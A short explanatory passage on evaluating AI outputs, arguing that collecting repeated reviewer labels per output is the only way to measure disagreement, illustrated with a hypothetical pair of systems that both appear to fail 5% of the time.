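Repeated labels are also the only way to measure disagreement. Suppose every reviewer would call the same 5% of one AI system's outputs unsafe. In another system, 10% of outputs are borderline, and half of the reviewers would call each of those unsafe. With one label per output, both systems appear to fail 5% of the time. With two labels per output, reviewers always agree about the first system but split on 5% of the second system's outputs.
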